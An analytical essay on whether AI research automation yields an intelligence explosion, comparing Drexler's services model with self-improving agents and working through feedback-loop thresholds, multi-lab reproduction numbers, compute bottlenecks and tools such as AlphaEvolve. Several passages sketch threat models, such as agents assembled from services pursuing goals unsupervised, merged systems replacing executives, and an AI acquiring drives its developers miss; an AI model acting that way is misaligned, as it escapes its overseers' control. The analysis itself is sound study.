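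Drexler thinks that one self-improving agent would be no simpler than thousands of separate services, because "drawing a conceptual boundary around a system does not simplify its contents". To keep improving itself, the agent would have to do everything a research organisation does, including proposing, building, testing and choosing between designs. Fitting all of this into one tightly integrated system that acts on its own would make the engineering harder. Drexler also argues that any breakthrough in machine learning that made the agent possible would make the services better too.

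Drexler concludes that research can be fully automated with "no locus of activity" that corresponds to self-improvement. The parts improve one another, and none rewrites itself. He also points out that an AI system's learning, unlike a person's, can happen outside the system that does the work. Self-driving cars, for example, can get better without modifying themselves. They can send records of millions of miles a day to a central service, which trains an improved version of the driving software, tests it and installs it in every car.

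This describes how companies develop AI well, but whether there is a "self" depends partly on where one draws the boundary. If one company owned all the services and used them to pursue a single plan, the company would be improving itself even though none of its programs was. That would be enough for Yudkowsky's argument, which requires unity of purpose but not a single program. Drexler accepts that automated research is compatible with strong centralisation and that accelerating progress could lead to it, so his argument doesn't support Hanson's expectation that gains will spread.

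### Explosive progress without an agent

Drexler argues in his first chapter that automating research is "the most direct path to an intelligence explosion". He expects the feedback to tighten as AI does more of the research, until progress has "no obvious limits". He thinks many people believe an explosion has to wait for a self-improving agent, so when that agent seems far off or impossible, they stop worrying about the speed of AI progress. He cites Chollet's 2017 essay as an example of this scepticism. But Drexler thinks the mechanism that could produce an explosion is already at work.

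Drexler also doesn't think people would slow the process down much. Basic research produces components such as algorithms and training methods, which don't act on the world by themselves, so he thinks it could continue with little human involvement. People would still guide the development of applications, but that happens outside the fast loop. Drexler therefore disagrees with Yudkowsky much more about the mechanism than about the speed, while Hanson disagrees with Yudkowsky about both.

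The blogger Scott Alexander, in his *Book Review* (2019), presented Drexler as saying that superintelligent services "would not self-improve", which is correct if it means that no service rewrites itself. According to the review, human researchers would still have to apply the services' insights, and automating every part of AI research would be an eccentric project that nobody would choose first. Those two claims are hard to reconcile with Drexler, who calls nearly complete automation of AI research a "natural consequence" of taking advanced AI seriously.

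However, Drexler's argument supports progress without an agent better than it supports fast progress. He writes that automation could raise the progress made per unit of human effort "without obvious bound", but that could happen without any acceleration. If one person with good tools does what a hundred people did before in the same time, progress per person has risen a hundredfold, but the work gets done no sooner. Whether progress speeds up depends on what the other 99 people do next and on whether there are enough chips for their experiments.

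### Friction and shared bottlenecks

Drexler's 2019 report describes research as tasks that AI takes over one at a time. His later essay for AI Prospects, written once language models could code and use tools, adds the idea of friction reduction, which is that people also attempt more when the steps become easier. For example, researchers once worked out by hand the calculus needed to train each new family of neural networks. After software took over this work, many more people could try designing a new network.

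Some tasks come up in nearly every project, such as coding, preparing data, keeping track of experiments and managing computing power. Drexler calls these shared bottlenecks. A better tool for one of them helps many fields at once, and it also helps the people who make the other tools. Drexler warns that relieving a single bottleneck brings only incremental change, but he thinks that breaking all of them would bring a revolution. Suppose an experiment takes four days of coding, three of preparing data and three of training. If coding becomes instant, the experiment takes six days instead of ten, so the team can run about 67 per cent more experiments in the same time. If all three steps take half as long, it can run twice as many as before.

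The essay also treats generality as a property of the whole set of tools rather than of the individual system. In 2019 Drexler had already argued that a collection of services could be general even if each one was narrow. He now adds that language models have "a more integrated kind of generality" of their own. They can interpret a request, choose and use tools, review the results and help train other models. He sees this generality as a useful way to connect the tools.

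This concession is bigger than Drexler makes it sound. In 2019 he supported his argument with examples of narrow systems, each built for one task, and coordination naturally seemed like one more narrow task. A language model that interprets the goal, picks the tools and evaluates the results does much of what the AGI agent was supposed to do. It need not modify itself or have goals of its own, so Drexler's main claim can still hold. But the claim now depends less on how narrow the tools are and more on how people choose to use a general one.

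### Would a single system do the job better?

Rohin Shah (2019), in a summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, accepted that services would probably come before a general agent but expected the agent to overtake them. He based this on the success of end-to-end training, in which developers train one system on a whole task instead of building its parts separately. This approach had already worked better in computer vision and language processing, and Shah thought robotics was going the same way. Separately built parts tend to be available sooner and need less computing power, but this early advantage disappears as data and computing power grow.

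In an email that Shah quotes, Drexler replied that the supposed flexibility and efficiency of a general agent come from the same illusion of simplicity. This addresses the claim that an agent would be less complex, but Shah had claimed that it would work better. Training may produce an extremely complicated network without anybody designing the complications. If so, the training process would do most of the work of fitting a research organisation into one system, which would require computing power more than engineering. Drexler's argument about complexity would then be much weaker.

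Ngo made a related objection about tasks that don't divide neatly. While writing his comments, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise it, and draw on a lot of other knowledge. He couldn't see how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote about them. People also use most of the same mental faculties for most tasks. If many services need similar faculties, it would be more efficient to combine them in one system, especially one that could learn a new task quickly without retraining.

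This applies to some parts of AI research more than others. Laboratories already divide a lot of the work among teams, and a team that speeds up training code doesn't need to keep the whole project in mind. Deciding which experiment to run next is more like writing Ngo's essay, because the decision may draw on a failed run from last month, a rumour about a competitor's method and a hunch about the data. Drexler can say that coordination is itself a task, but Ngo expected the system doing it to need broad knowledge of the world and long-term plans. He guessed that Drexler would divide this coordinator into bounded services too. If so, they disagree about whether a divided system could compete with a unified one. Neither of them had evidence that could settle the question in 2019, but the later success of general language models has made Ngo's side look stronger.

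A commenter on Shah's post, jvmncs, described an arrangement between the two. A translation service, a text classifier and a keyboard's autocorrect could all rely on one language model and send their errors back to train it, which would improve all three. The services would remain separate, with separate users, but share a growing core. Shah broadly agreed, and added that the core would become harder for people to interpret as it adapted to the services.

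Alexander questioned whether agency and intelligence can be separated as easily as Drexler suggests. A good researcher decides which book to read, whose advice to ask for and which part of the problem to attempt first. AI systems had so far solved hard problems without making many choices like these, but Alexander wondered whether systems that could make them would eventually do better. He also wondered whether agents might be easier to produce than services. An AI trained in a simulated world to be a good general reasoner might acquire drives of its own, as humans did through evolution, and its developers might not notice. Drexler agrees that some work will require broad knowledge and the ability to learn while doing it, but he thinks a system can have both and remain a service.

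### Unnecessary does not mean unbuilt

Even if Drexler is right that services can do everything a self-improving agent could do, people might still build the agent because they are curious or want to be first. Drexler argues at length that an AGI agent offers "no compelling value", but he also writes that people want one so much that someone will probably build it "unless actively prevented", and that advanced services would make it easier to build. Four years later, in *"Reframing Superintelligence" + LLMs + 4 years*, he wrote that dangerous superintelligent agents could emerge "with relative ease, and perhaps unavoidably". His model is also partly advice, since he recommends that developers keep to services, which he thinks is safer.

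The harder question is how long the world would have services without agents. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI safety, asked under Shah's post why someone wouldn't assemble an agent from services as soon as the services were good enough. A service that makes plans, another that carries them out and an internet connection might be enough. Shah thought that Drexler wouldn't call the result an AGI agent, because nobody had trained the whole system to pursue one long-term goal. But he agreed that the gap between services and agents was a crux, and that Drexler's arguments for it weren't strong enough to convince everyone. Dai's argument is stronger, because if the assembled system pursues a goal for months without supervision, it matters little whether it meets Drexler's definition.

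Competition might produce agents even if nobody sets out to build one. Ngo described a chief executive who can no longer improve on the strategy that one AI proposes or on the way another carries it out. The company then has no reason to keep the executive and may merge the systems and tell them to maximise shareholder value. By Ngo's account, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats. But he also argued that competition gives leaders little incentive to hand over strategy, because speed matters less in strategy than in tactics, leaders can choose among plans that an AI suggests, and powerful people like to keep their authority. That may hold for a head of government, but it is less convincing for the thousands of smaller decisions in a research programme, where waiting for a person slows the work and nobody loses much status by delegating.

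Even so, an agent could exist without being the main cause of AI progress. An agent assembled from services that researchers already use would be faster mostly because it cut out the people. That would double the pace if people account for half the time each round of research takes, but it would hardly matter if they account for a twentieth. Ngo expected agents to gain more, because he thought they would have a more efficient internal structure and would work harder at improving themselves. On Drexler's assumptions the advantage would be small, because people would already have left the fast loop of basic research. But by then services would be choosing the experiments, running them and building the next services with hardly anyone involved, and an outside observer might struggle to distinguish this from a system improving itself.

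## Must feedback run through one system to accelerate progress?

Drexler claims that relieving one bottleneck in research changes little, while relieving all of them changes everything. To test this with simple arithmetic, suppose a project has ten one-day steps that must be done in order. If a tool makes one step instantaneous, the project takes nine days instead of ten, so the team works 1.11 times as fast. If tools make nine steps instantaneous, the project takes one day and the team works ten times as fast.

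The general rule is Amdahl's law. The computer architect Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that extra processors do little for a program if part of it has to run in sequence. If a tool speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s*, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − *p* + *p* ÷ *s*)

Even if *s* is infinite, the speed-up can't exceed 1 ÷ (1 − *p*), because the rest of the work takes as long as before.

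| Steps made instantaneous | Days left | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 |
| 8 | 2 | 5 |
| 9 | 1 | 10 |
| 10 | 0 | no limit |

Drexler is right about the general pattern. Each tool saves one day, but the first makes the team 11 per cent faster and the ninth doubles its speed, so anyone who judged the ninth by the first would badly underestimate it. His claim is too strong, though, both when nearly all the steps are automated and when only one is. Automating nine of the ten steps makes the project ten times as fast, which most people would call a revolution. And a single bottleneck matters a great deal if it takes up most of the time. If one step took six of the ten days, removing it would make the project two and a half times as fast.

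The result is the same whether one AI or nine separate tools do the nine steps. But Amdahl's law describes a one-off gain. A team that becomes ten times as fast stays at that speed unless feedback from its results makes it faster still.

### Adding up the loops

Cunningham and colleagues model this feedback with a quantity they call algorithmic efficiency. It is the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of capability, so a method that halves the computing power needed doubles algorithmic efficiency. Algorithmic efficiency and the computing power used in training together determine how capable the AI is.

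Algorithmic efficiency affects its own later growth through two loops. In the self-feedback loop, the methods researchers have already found make the next ones easier or harder to find, whether or not AI does any of the research. In the core loop, better methods produce a more capable AI, which helps find more methods.

An elasticity measures each link in a loop. If a 1 per cent gain in efficiency makes the AI 0.5 per cent more capable, the elasticity of that link is 0.5. If a 1 per cent more capable AI raises the rate of discovery by 0.5 per cent, the next link also has an elasticity of 0.5. The whole path from efficiency to discovery then has a strength of 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. Elasticities multiply along a path, and the strengths of different paths add up. With human labour, computing power and other outside inputs held constant, progress speeds up if

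the sum, over all paths, of the product of the elasticities along each path > 1

The threshold is 1 because growth is measured as a percentage of current efficiency. When efficiency is 10 per cent higher, keeping the same percentage growth takes 10 per cent more improvement each year. Growth speeds up if the rate of discovery rises by more than 10 per cent and slows down if it rises by less. In traditional industries from farming to semiconductors, the self-feedback loop has a strength well below 1, so steady growth has required more and more research effort.

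The sum can exceed 1 even if every path is weak. Suppose the self-feedback loop has a strength of 0.3, and better algorithms also improve three separate tools, one each for writing code, cleaning data and scheduling experiments. If each tool adds a path with a strength of 0.25, the sum is 1.05.

| Paths at work | Sum | Growth rate each time efficiency doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Self-feedback only | 0.30 | falls by 38 per cent |
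| With one tool | 0.55 | falls by 27 per cent |
| With two tools | 0.80 | falls by 13 per cent |
| With all three | 1.05 | rises by 4 per cent |

No tool comes close to the threshold alone, and removing any one of them ends the acceleration. A single general AI with one path of strength 0.75 would give the same total, so the condition doesn't favour one system or many tools. Acceleration can also be slow after the threshold is passed. At a total of 1.05, efficiency would have to double 20 times before its growth rate doubled once.

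### Why an acceleration may not last

The example assumes the elasticities stay constant, but they often change. In the ten-step project, each step starts with an elasticity of 0.1, because making it 1 per cent faster saves about 0.1 per cent of the total time. Once a step is nearly instantaneous, its elasticity is close to zero, and the remaining steps matter more.

The same can happen to algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues consider a model that uses compute for two processes, only one of which AI can improve. Once that process needs little compute, improving it further hardly reduces the total, and the acceleration ends. They call this temporary acceleration a growth spurt. Some improvements also have a low limit. For example, a kernel that already runs at half the chip's maximum speed can get at most twice as fast.

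Progress could also accelerate only in a narrow area. AI might get better and better at optimising algorithms, which would keep the feedback loop going, while its ability to do other useful work improves no faster than before.

These limits apply both to a set of tools and to a single system. A set of tools that passes the threshold this year can fall below it next year unless someone builds tools for the new bottlenecks. A single AI that improves only its strongest skills has the same problem. A more general system could turn to a new bottleneck without waiting for anyone to build another tool, but only if it were good enough at that kind of work.

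### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

To find out whether today's AI passes the threshold, Cunningham and colleagues rearranged their condition into three factors:

return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

They estimated the return to research by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They assumed both triple every year, which gives a return of 1. For the last factor, they measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. They compared models' scores with the computing power used to train them and got a value of about 6.5.

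The middle factor therefore has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index would have to make research about 15 per cent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would pass the threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 raised its research productivity by that much.

The actual gain is estimated at about 9 per cent per point. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and by 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. A 9 per cent gain, compounded over 16 points, is roughly a factor of four.

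The conclusion that the feedback is still too weak depends on very rough numbers. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and if the true figure were two, the gain would be only about 4 per cent per point. Speeding up engineers also doesn't speed up research as a whole in proportion. But the 9 per cent is an average over the whole period, and the gains have probably been growing. If the entire fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each would have been worth about 19 per cent, which is above the threshold.

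The threshold could also change. One estimate they cite is that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still tripled, each point would have to add only about 7 per cent, so the estimated 9 per cent would be enough. On the other hand, research effort may now be growing much faster than they assumed, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

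Other researchers put the return to research higher. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concludes that AI software has probably improved faster than the number of researchers has grown. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that if algorithms have improved faster than research inputs have grown, the returns look high enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of research. But, as its title implies, having more researchers work in parallel may not speed up research enough.

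The METR note calls its own calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and says it can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The difference between 9 and 15 is therefore not a measured gap. The calibration is more useful for identifying the number that matters most, which is how much an improvement in AI speeds up research. Almost no direct evidence exists on that number. The calibration can't help to choose between one self-improving system and many tools, because it puts all AI on a single scale of capability.

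### A reproduction number for improvements

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar threshold by a different route and extends it to several laboratories. Burtsev's reproduction number plays the same role as *k* in Yudkowsky's reactor example, but it measures how much further improvement an improvement in AI leads to. It has three parts:

- Recursive gain is how much an improvement in AI would raise the productivity of later AI research if none of the benefit got lost.
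- The surviving share, which Burtsev calls "operational closure", is the part of that gain that reaches the next generation of AI. An idea from an AI is worth nothing to the next model if it fails evaluation or nobody has the computing power to test it.
- Hardening is the rate at which research becomes more difficult as it advances.

reproduction number = recursive gain × surviving share ÷ hardening

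As in the reactor, the effect of a small improvement grows each round if the number is above 1 and fades if it is below.

In one of Burtsev's scenarios, the recursive gain is 3, half of it survives and hardening is 2, so the reproduction number starts at 0.75. As AI improves, more of the gain survives, and the number climbs to about 1.06. Research then becomes so hard that the number drops below 1 again. AI still reaches the level that Burtsev labels artificial general intelligence after about 13 years, compared with 24 years without any feedback. In a weaker scenario, the number never reaches 1, but AI still reaches that level more than two years sooner than it would without feedback. Burtsev chose these values to illustrate the mechanism, and nobody has measured them.

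If improvements affect research immediately, this threshold is essentially the one in the elasticity condition. In the three-tool example, the tools' paths add up to 0.75 and the self-feedback loop is 0.7 short of 1, so the reproduction number is 0.75/0.7, or about 1.07.

More money doesn't necessarily change the reproduction number. If a laboratory doubles its staff and computing power, it makes discoveries faster, but it also uses up the easy ones faster. Rapid progress is therefore not evidence that AI is amplifying its own improvement, and a laboratory could pass the threshold without anyone noticing at first. The delay between an improvement and its return as better research doesn't move the threshold for a single laboratory, but it limits how fast capability can grow. With a reproduction number of 1.1 and a six-month delay, the extra capability would take at least about three and a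 half years to double, however much the laboratory spent.

### Two laboratories that help each other

Laboratories reuse one another's software, read one another's papers and hire one another's staff. If two laboratories each had a reproduction number of 0.7, either one on its own would turn an improvement worth 1 into further improvements worth 0.7, then 0.49, and so on until the effect disappeared.

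Now suppose that an improvement worth 1 at either laboratory also leads to an improvement worth 0.4 at the other. If both begin with 1, each gets 0.7 from its own work and 0.4 from the other's in the next round, for a total of 1.1. The round after that gives 1.1 × 1.1, or 1.21. The improvements keep growing because each laboratory benefits from the other's work, whereas at either laboratory alone they would shrink each round.

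The result is the same if only one laboratory makes the first improvement. In the next round, it has 0.7 and the other has 0.4, again a total of 1.1. In the following round, the first has 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.65 and the second has 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.56, for a total of 1.21. The total keeps growing by 10 per cent a round, while the gap between the two shrinks.

With a transfer of only 0.2, each laboratory gets 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9, and the improvements fade.

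| Transfer in each direction | Joint reproduction number | An initial improvement of 1, after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 0.03 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.35 |
| 0.4 | 1.1 | 2.6 |

For any number of laboratories, Burtsev puts these values in a grid, with each laboratory's own number on the diagonal and the transfers between laboratories in the other cells. The joint number is the grid's spectral radius, which here is the factor by which the total eventually grows or shrinks each round. Ten laboratories with reproduction numbers of 0.7 would pass the threshold if the transfer from each laboratory to every other were just 0.04, because each would receive 9 × 0.04 = 0.36 from the others.

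However, the gains must flow in both directions. If one laboratory copies everything from the other and gives nothing in return, the joint number stays at 0.7. For two laboratories with the same number, the joint number is that number plus the square root of the product of the two transfers. Transfers of 0.8 in one direction and 0.1 in the other give about 0.98, just below the threshold, even though their total is larger than in the example with 0.4 each way.

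Burtsev proves the network result for a case with no delays. The result is also local, meaning it describes small changes while the gains, the transfers and the difficulty of research stay roughly constant. A pair that starts at 1.1 will drop below 1 if research becomes hard enough. The calculation also assumes each laboratory can use what it receives on top of its own discoveries, which is not true when both find the same trick in the same month.

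Burtsev compared simulations of three closed laboratories, which share very little, with an open network of three developers, none of which passes the threshold alone. The open network put 20 per cent less effort into research but got from artificial general intelligence to superintelligence in 2.8 years, while the closed laboratories took about six. This result follows from the strong transfers that Burtsev assumed for the open network, so it is not a forecast.

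Feedback therefore doesn't have to run through one system to accelerate progress. Hanson and Drexler's mechanism is sound in this respect, and anyone who inspected each laboratory separately could miss an acceleration already under way. But by the same mathematics, a single system may have two advantages. An improvement inside one system may reach everything the system does, which would mean a higher transfer, and it may get there sooner. Yudkowsky doubts that different AI projects could trade improvements, which in these terms is a guess that the transfers are small. Separate laboratories might instead have the advantage of finding different things. Finding out which effect is larger would require measuring them.

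### Can better ideas replace experiments?

The examples so far assume that AI can turn more thinking into faster progress, but many ideas need testing on expensive chips. In economics, the elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. If the elasticity between computing power and research effort is above 1, a laboratory short of chips can compensate by planning its experiments better or running smaller ones. If it is below 1, the shortage eventually limits progress, however many automated researchers the laboratory has.

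Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how easily computing power can substitute for researchers from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If the companies responded by using much more computing power per employee, the two are probably good substitutes.

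The answer depended on how they measured computing power. When they used the total available for research, the elasticity was 2.58, so computing power and researchers looked like close substitutes. But realistic experiments need more computing power as frontier models grow. When they instead counted how many experiments near the size of a frontier model each company could run, the estimate was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one was statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra research effort achieves nothing without more experiments.

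Under the first result, AI could accelerate its own progress on a fixed stock of chips if the returns to research were high enough. Under the second, it could do so only if past discoveries made new ones so much easier that even a constant human staff would produce explosive progress, a condition Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

Neither estimate is reliable. They come from only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training. A later estimate for OpenAI in 2024 implies that experiments used about nine times as much computing as final training. This error would not matter if the ratio had stayed constant, but if it changed over time, both estimates could be wrong, and they warn that the one based on frontier experiments could be "badly wrong". A different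 way of calculating computing prices also reduced their first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the dividing line of 1.

Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, later called the findings inconclusive. They suggest that laboratories give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and measure how much progress each makes. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much faster they would advance with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

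They also cite a METR experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but nearly stopped making progress after spending a few thousand dollars. People could still make the training 1 per cent faster for roughly $2,500. The agents' results come from a single run, so they are only weak evidence that buying more AI thinking soon stops helping.

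A shortage of computing power could also limit the final training runs. There is evidence that many algorithmic improvements work best in very large models. If the size of training runs stopped growing, better algorithms might eventually stop making AI more capable. But Cunningham and colleagues note that researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because they expected runs to keep growing. Researchers with a fixed supply of chips might look for and find other methods.

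### When the human share keeps shrinking

In the ten-step project, the one step that still takes a day limits the speed-up to tenfold. But researchers could automate half of that step, then half of what remains. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses a model in which AI never takes over all of research but the human share can keep shrinking. In this model, progress can still accelerate indefinitely if that share shrinks fast enough.

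In the model, AI's capability and efficiency must both grow fast enough, and neither can make up for the other. Capability here means the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. If it grows too slowly, the tasks left to humans become the bottleneck. Efficiency is the amount of work AI does per unit of computing power. If it grows too slowly, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks, and each task gets less AI work.

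The remaining human work limits the speed-up less if other work can partly replace it. If it can't, a human share of one tenth limits the speed-up to tenfold, as in Amdahl's law. With the degree of substitution that Tadepalli assumes as a baseline, the limit would be more than 350-fold.

Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of total research effort so far has made AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the factor of two that acceleration needs. Acceleration also requires capability to grow fast enough, and it appears to be growing much faster than necessary. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities, and efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 per cent. Tadepalli warns that the 49 per cent is not a probability. The model leaves out the computing power that experiments need, which could be the most important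 bottleneck. Its estimate of how quickly AI takes over research is based on the length of the software and research tasks that AI can complete, but a short task may be hard to automate for other reasons.

This result is compatible with the finding that feedback is still too weak. Cunningham and colleagues estimated how strong feedback has been recently, while Tadepalli asked whether progress would accelerate if automation trends continued.

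The capability requirement also matters if progress comes from many tools. In the usual models, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. For the same reason, a million copies of a program that cleans data will not invent a new architecture. A collection of tools can meet the requirement only if the tools have different abilities and together cover nearly all of the work.

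### Chips, money and the wider economy

Better software is only one way AI can lead to better AI. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an innovation network in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive. For example, AI can help engineers design better chips, which then run more AI. The model also has an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. As in the examples with three tools and two laboratories, no single loop has to be strong enough by itself.

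In one simulation, AI does all software research but only 5 per cent of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the same work by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, reports that automating 13 per cent of tasks in every sector would be enough for explosive growth. Automating 8 per cent would double the long-run growth rate.

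These figures are so low partly because the calculations leave out bottlenecks. They assume that a given percentage increase in AI work always adds the same percentage to output, however plentiful AI work already is. In the ten-step project, by contrast, making 13 per cent of the work instantaneous would speed it up by only about 15 per cent. The 13 per cent figure is therefore best treated as a result about an economy without bottlenecks. Davidson and colleagues say that bottlenecks are important in the real economy, but they argue that AI could overcome them by taking over new tasks fast enough. They add that an economy only just past the threshold might take many decades to explode.

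Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* compares three of the loops, assuming that AI can already do all AI research. It puts the chance that better software alone could sustain accelerating progress at about 50 per cent. The chance is about 65 per cent for better chip technology, about 80 per cent for producing more chips, and higher still for all three together. These figures are judgements rather than measurements. The software loop has the lowest figure, but it is the only one that a single AI could run by itself on the computers it already has. The other two involve chip designers, factories and investors.

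## How have specialised tools changed AI research?

If Drexler's argument about friction is right, researchers attempt more when a tool makes one step of AI research easier, and they put some of what they gain into better tools. This can be tested on particular tools, because it is often possible to find out what people did before a tool arrived and what changed afterwards. The oldest example in Drexler's essay for AI Prospects is software that does calculus.

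### Automatic differentiation

A training program needs the gradient to know which way to adjust each weight. The gradient measures how much the model's error would change if each weight rose slightly. When researchers worked out the formulas by hand and then coded them, mistakes were common and hard to notice, because a network with a slightly wrong gradient often still learns, but does so badly.

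Suppose a model multiplies its input by a single weight, *w*. The input is 3, the correct answer is 10 and *w* is 2, so the model outputs 6. The error is −4, and squaring it gives a loss of 16. In terms of *w*, the loss is (3*w* − 10)². Differentiating this by hand gives 2 × (3*w* − 10) × 3, which is −24 at *w* = 2. Raising *w* by 0.01 therefore lowers the loss by about 0.24.

Automatic differentiation computes the same derivative without a formula for the whole model. The software records each elementary operation as the model runs, and it has a rule for the derivative of each one.

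| Operation | Result | Derivative of this operation |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply *w* by 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Subtract 10 | −4 | 1 |
| Square | 16 | 2 × −4 = −8 |

Multiplying the last column gives −24. If a researcher then changes the model so that it squares the 6 and divides by 4 before comparing the result with the correct answer, someone working by hand has to derive a new formula. The software adds two operations, squaring the 6 (derivative 12) and dividing by 4 (derivative ¼). It updates the last derivative to −2 and gets 3 × 12 × ¼ × 1 × −2 = −18. In a network with millions of weights, a single backward pass through the operations gives every derivative, using a few times as much computation as running the model once.

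The Finnish mathematician Seppo Linnainmaa described this method in 1970. Theano, a software library that researchers at the University of Montreal developed from the late 2000s, made it easy for people in machine learning to use. Theano also ran the calculations on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that now do most AI training. Its successors include TensorFlow and PyTorch.

Drexler credits these libraries, along with large datasets and GPUs, with setting off the deep learning revolution. All three arrived at about the same time, so it is hard to say how much the libraries contributed, and he offers no measurement. But his explanation of how they helped is convincing, because they almost eliminated a step that had discouraged people from trying new designs. The libraries applied fixed rules of calculus and were not themselves AI.

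### Searching for settings and architectures

Researchers also have to choose hyperparameters, the settings that training doesn't adjust, such as how far to move the weights after each batch of examples. The simplest systematic method is a grid search, which lists values for each setting, trains a model with every combination of the listed values, and keeps the best. Multi-fidelity methods save computing power by testing most combinations only in short runs. In one version, the program trains 64 combinations for an hour each, continues training only the best quarter, and then repeats the cut.

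| Combinations still running | Each trained for a total of | Additional training |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 hour | 64 hours |
| 16 | 4 hours | 48 hours |
| 4 | 16 hours | 48 hours |
| 1 | 64 hours | 48 hours |

This takes 208 hours, whereas training all 64 combinations to the end would take 4,096, about 20 times as many. Drexler's claim that such methods often save a factor of ten over a naive grid search is therefore reasonable, though a naive grid search is a weak baseline, since an experienced researcher would also have abandoned most of the bad runs early. The method may also drop a setting after the first hour that starts slowly but would have ended well. The rule for dropping poor runs is ordinary sorting rather than AI, although related methods fit a statistical model to past runs to decide what to try next.

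Neural architecture search was more ambitious, because it used AI to design AI. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google trained one neural network to propose designs for others and rewarded it when those designs classified images accurately. The search tested 12,800 designs on 800 GPUs. The best design had an error rate of 3.65 per cent on a standard set of images, 0.09 percentage points lower than the best comparable design by people.

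Later work suggested that sophisticated search methods added little. In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (2019), Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar picked designs at random, stopped training the poor ones early, and did at least as well as a leading search method. If random choice works that well, most of the credit belongs to the people who decided which designs the program could choose from. Human researchers developed the transformer, which frontier models still use, in 2017. Drexler claims only that architecture search can find good versions of a new concept after someone else has come up with it.

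### AlphaEvolve

Architecture search chose from a menu that people had written. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, can write new code. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, the system's white paper, describe a division of labour in which a person defines the problem and the system looks for a solution. The person supplies a working program, which can be crude, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluation function that runs any version of the program and returns one or more scores. After that, the system repeats a loop:

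1. It draws a promising program from its database, along with other past programs to serve as inspiration.
2. It puts these into a prompt with their scores and any background material.
3. A language model proposes changes to the code. The 2025 version used two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash for a large number of ideas and the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better ones.
4. The system applies the changes, runs the new program and scores it.
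5. It stores the result, which may become the starting point for a later round.

Scoring can take a lot of computation, so new programs are run on easy tests first and move to harder ones only if they do well, much as in multi-fidelity search. The database keeps a variety of programs instead of just the top scorers, because a mediocre program may contain an idea that becomes useful later. If the language model proposes nonsense, it does little harm because it gets a low score. Because the method relies on these scores, it works only where a machine can do the scoring, and Novikov and colleagues exclude problems that need experiments by hand.

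Within these limits, AlphaEvolve found things that experts had missed. Mathematicians had known since 1969 how to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices with 49 multiplications, and AlphaEvolve found a method for matrices of complex numbers that needs 48. But its effect on AI development came from more routine work. Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), reports that the system made one important matrix-multiplication kernel 23 per cent faster, which shortened Gemini's training by 1 per cent.

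Speeding up the kernel by 23 per cent cut total training time by only 1 per cent because the kernel accounts for only part of the training. By Amdahl's law, these figures imply that the kernel took about 5 per cent of the training time, so even an instantaneous kernel would have saved only about 5 per cent. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assumed, they improve by 1 per cent roughly every three days. The saving was worthwhile on an expensive training run, but it did not noticeably change the pace of AI progress.

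AlphaEvolve also wrote a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. When the system was announced, the rule had been running for more than a year and was recovering an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing resources. AlphaEvolve also sped up FlashAttention, a widely used kernel for transformers, by as much as 32.5 per cent, and removed unnecessary parts from a circuit in a forthcoming version of the TPU, Google's AI chip. Google DeepMind says that optimising a kernel now takes days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert work. This may matter more for Drexler's argument than the 1 per cent, because it makes more kernels worth optimising.

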